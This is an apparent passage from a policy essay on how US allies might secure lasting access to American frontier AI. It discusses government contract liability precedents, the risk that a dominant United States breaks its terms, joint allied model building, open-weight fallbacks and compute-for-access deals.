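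The U.S. government has paid damages before when a change in the law broke its contracts. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators encouraged financial institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress banned that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable because its contracts had assigned it the risk of a change in the law. By 2012, the government had paid only $2.28 billion on about 125 such claims, out of $34.34 billion sought.

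Another case is closer to an ally's position. Two oil companies paid $156 million in advance for offshore leases, and Congress then added new conditions for starting exploration. The Supreme Court ruled that the companies were entitled to their money back.

The US government is generally not liable for "public and general" acts, and it might argue that an order withdrawing a model from all foreign users was such an act. The contract should therefore state that the United States pays even if a new law or security order prevents delivery. Congress would also have to authorise this promise clearly, because an agency alone cannot sign away Congress's power to regulate.

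Suing would be harder for an ally than for a company. Under the Tucker Act, companies can bring contract claims against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. The court can award money, but it cannot order the government to continue a project or hand over a model. Unless Congress provides otherwise, it also cannot hear claims "growing out of or dependent upon" a treaty (US Code, GovInfo). People meant to benefit from an American promise to an ally may have no claim either. In *Kwan v. U.S.*, Korean veterans failed to enforce a commitment the United States had made to South Korea.

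An ally might avoid the treaty rule by putting the termination payment in a separate contract. In an old case about money from an international arbitration, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the rule applies only if the right itself comes from a treaty, so it did not block claimants who relied on an act of Congress. But a court might still consider a contract that pays out when a treaty ends "dependent" on the treaty. It would be safer for Congress to pass a law that approves the payment, provides the money and allows the ally to sue.

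### After a decisive advantage

These terms work best while the United States has something to lose by breaking them. If it developed AI that gave it an overwhelming military and economic lead, it could easily afford the damages and might no longer need its allies' contributions. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, the essay that sets out Forethought's middle-power plan, considers what Britain could realistically do if the United States then denied it access, and finds that the only sensible alternative is siding with China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for joining a superpower and hoping that it will respect your sovereignty after it wins.

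Terms that work without American cooperation during a dispute would hold up better than refunds, court judgments or exit clauses, which need it. An ally could still keep benefits it had already received, run a model in its own data centre, or collect money from a neutral bank. Even these arrangements would not protect it against force, and an older model might be a poor defence against a much stronger one. The ally would have to secure them before the American lead became decisive, and it might not recognise that moment.

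A contract would be weakest when an ally had the most to lose, if the United States became so powerful that it no longer needed allies. That might not happen, because its lead could grow slowly or rivals could catch up. If it did happen, the United States would still have courts, elections and a Congress, and it might keep its agreements because it wanted other countries to trust it, but an ally cannot count on any of this.

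### Not buying in

An ally could also decline a share and build models with other allies instead. Leicht roughly estimates that competing with the best American models would cost $500 billion over four years, including $275 billion to $300 billion for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. The total is more than three times what the eight allies would pay under Forethought's draft treaty, although the two figures cover different things.

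Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, which leaves the European Union, Canada and Australia to pay for most of it. They would own the result but depend on one another's budgets and probably on American-designed chips. National projects are cheaper, and South Korea produced four notable models in the first half of 2026, though Brookings notes they do not match the best American and Chinese systems.

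Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a cheaper option. Nobody can take back a copy that an ally has downloaded, so the ally gets a lasting right that it would struggle to obtain from Washington. Brookings recommends keeping such models as a fallback. Some of the strongest are Chinese. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two new models under a permissive licence, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. An ally that relied on them would need its own computers and would depend on foreign developers for new versions. Its security services might also object to Chinese software in hospitals or power grids.

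Most allies already use the third option, buying access from American companies. Customers pay as they go, so they have little money to lose if the service stops, but they can lose the service quickly, as the June order showed. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington also has a say in which NATO allies can use the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

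US decisions can affect even a close ally's safety testers. In September, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). By 11 October, it had dropped its request that the companies hold back the models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report.

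An ally could try to make its commercial access to American AI more secure. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht recommends "compute-for-access", in which the ally hosts data centres for American AI companies and they guarantee it access to their models at least as good as American customers get. Chatham House similarly suggests trading a country's specialised capabilities for long-term access. A company's guarantee cannot override a US government order, so the ally should insist on the right to use the data centres for other models if its access stops.

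For most allies, buying commercial access and keeping enough computing at home to run an open-weight model in an emergency would put far less money at risk than buying a founding share. They would give up a vote and a share of the profits, and would have no claim to any model that the United States decided not to sell.
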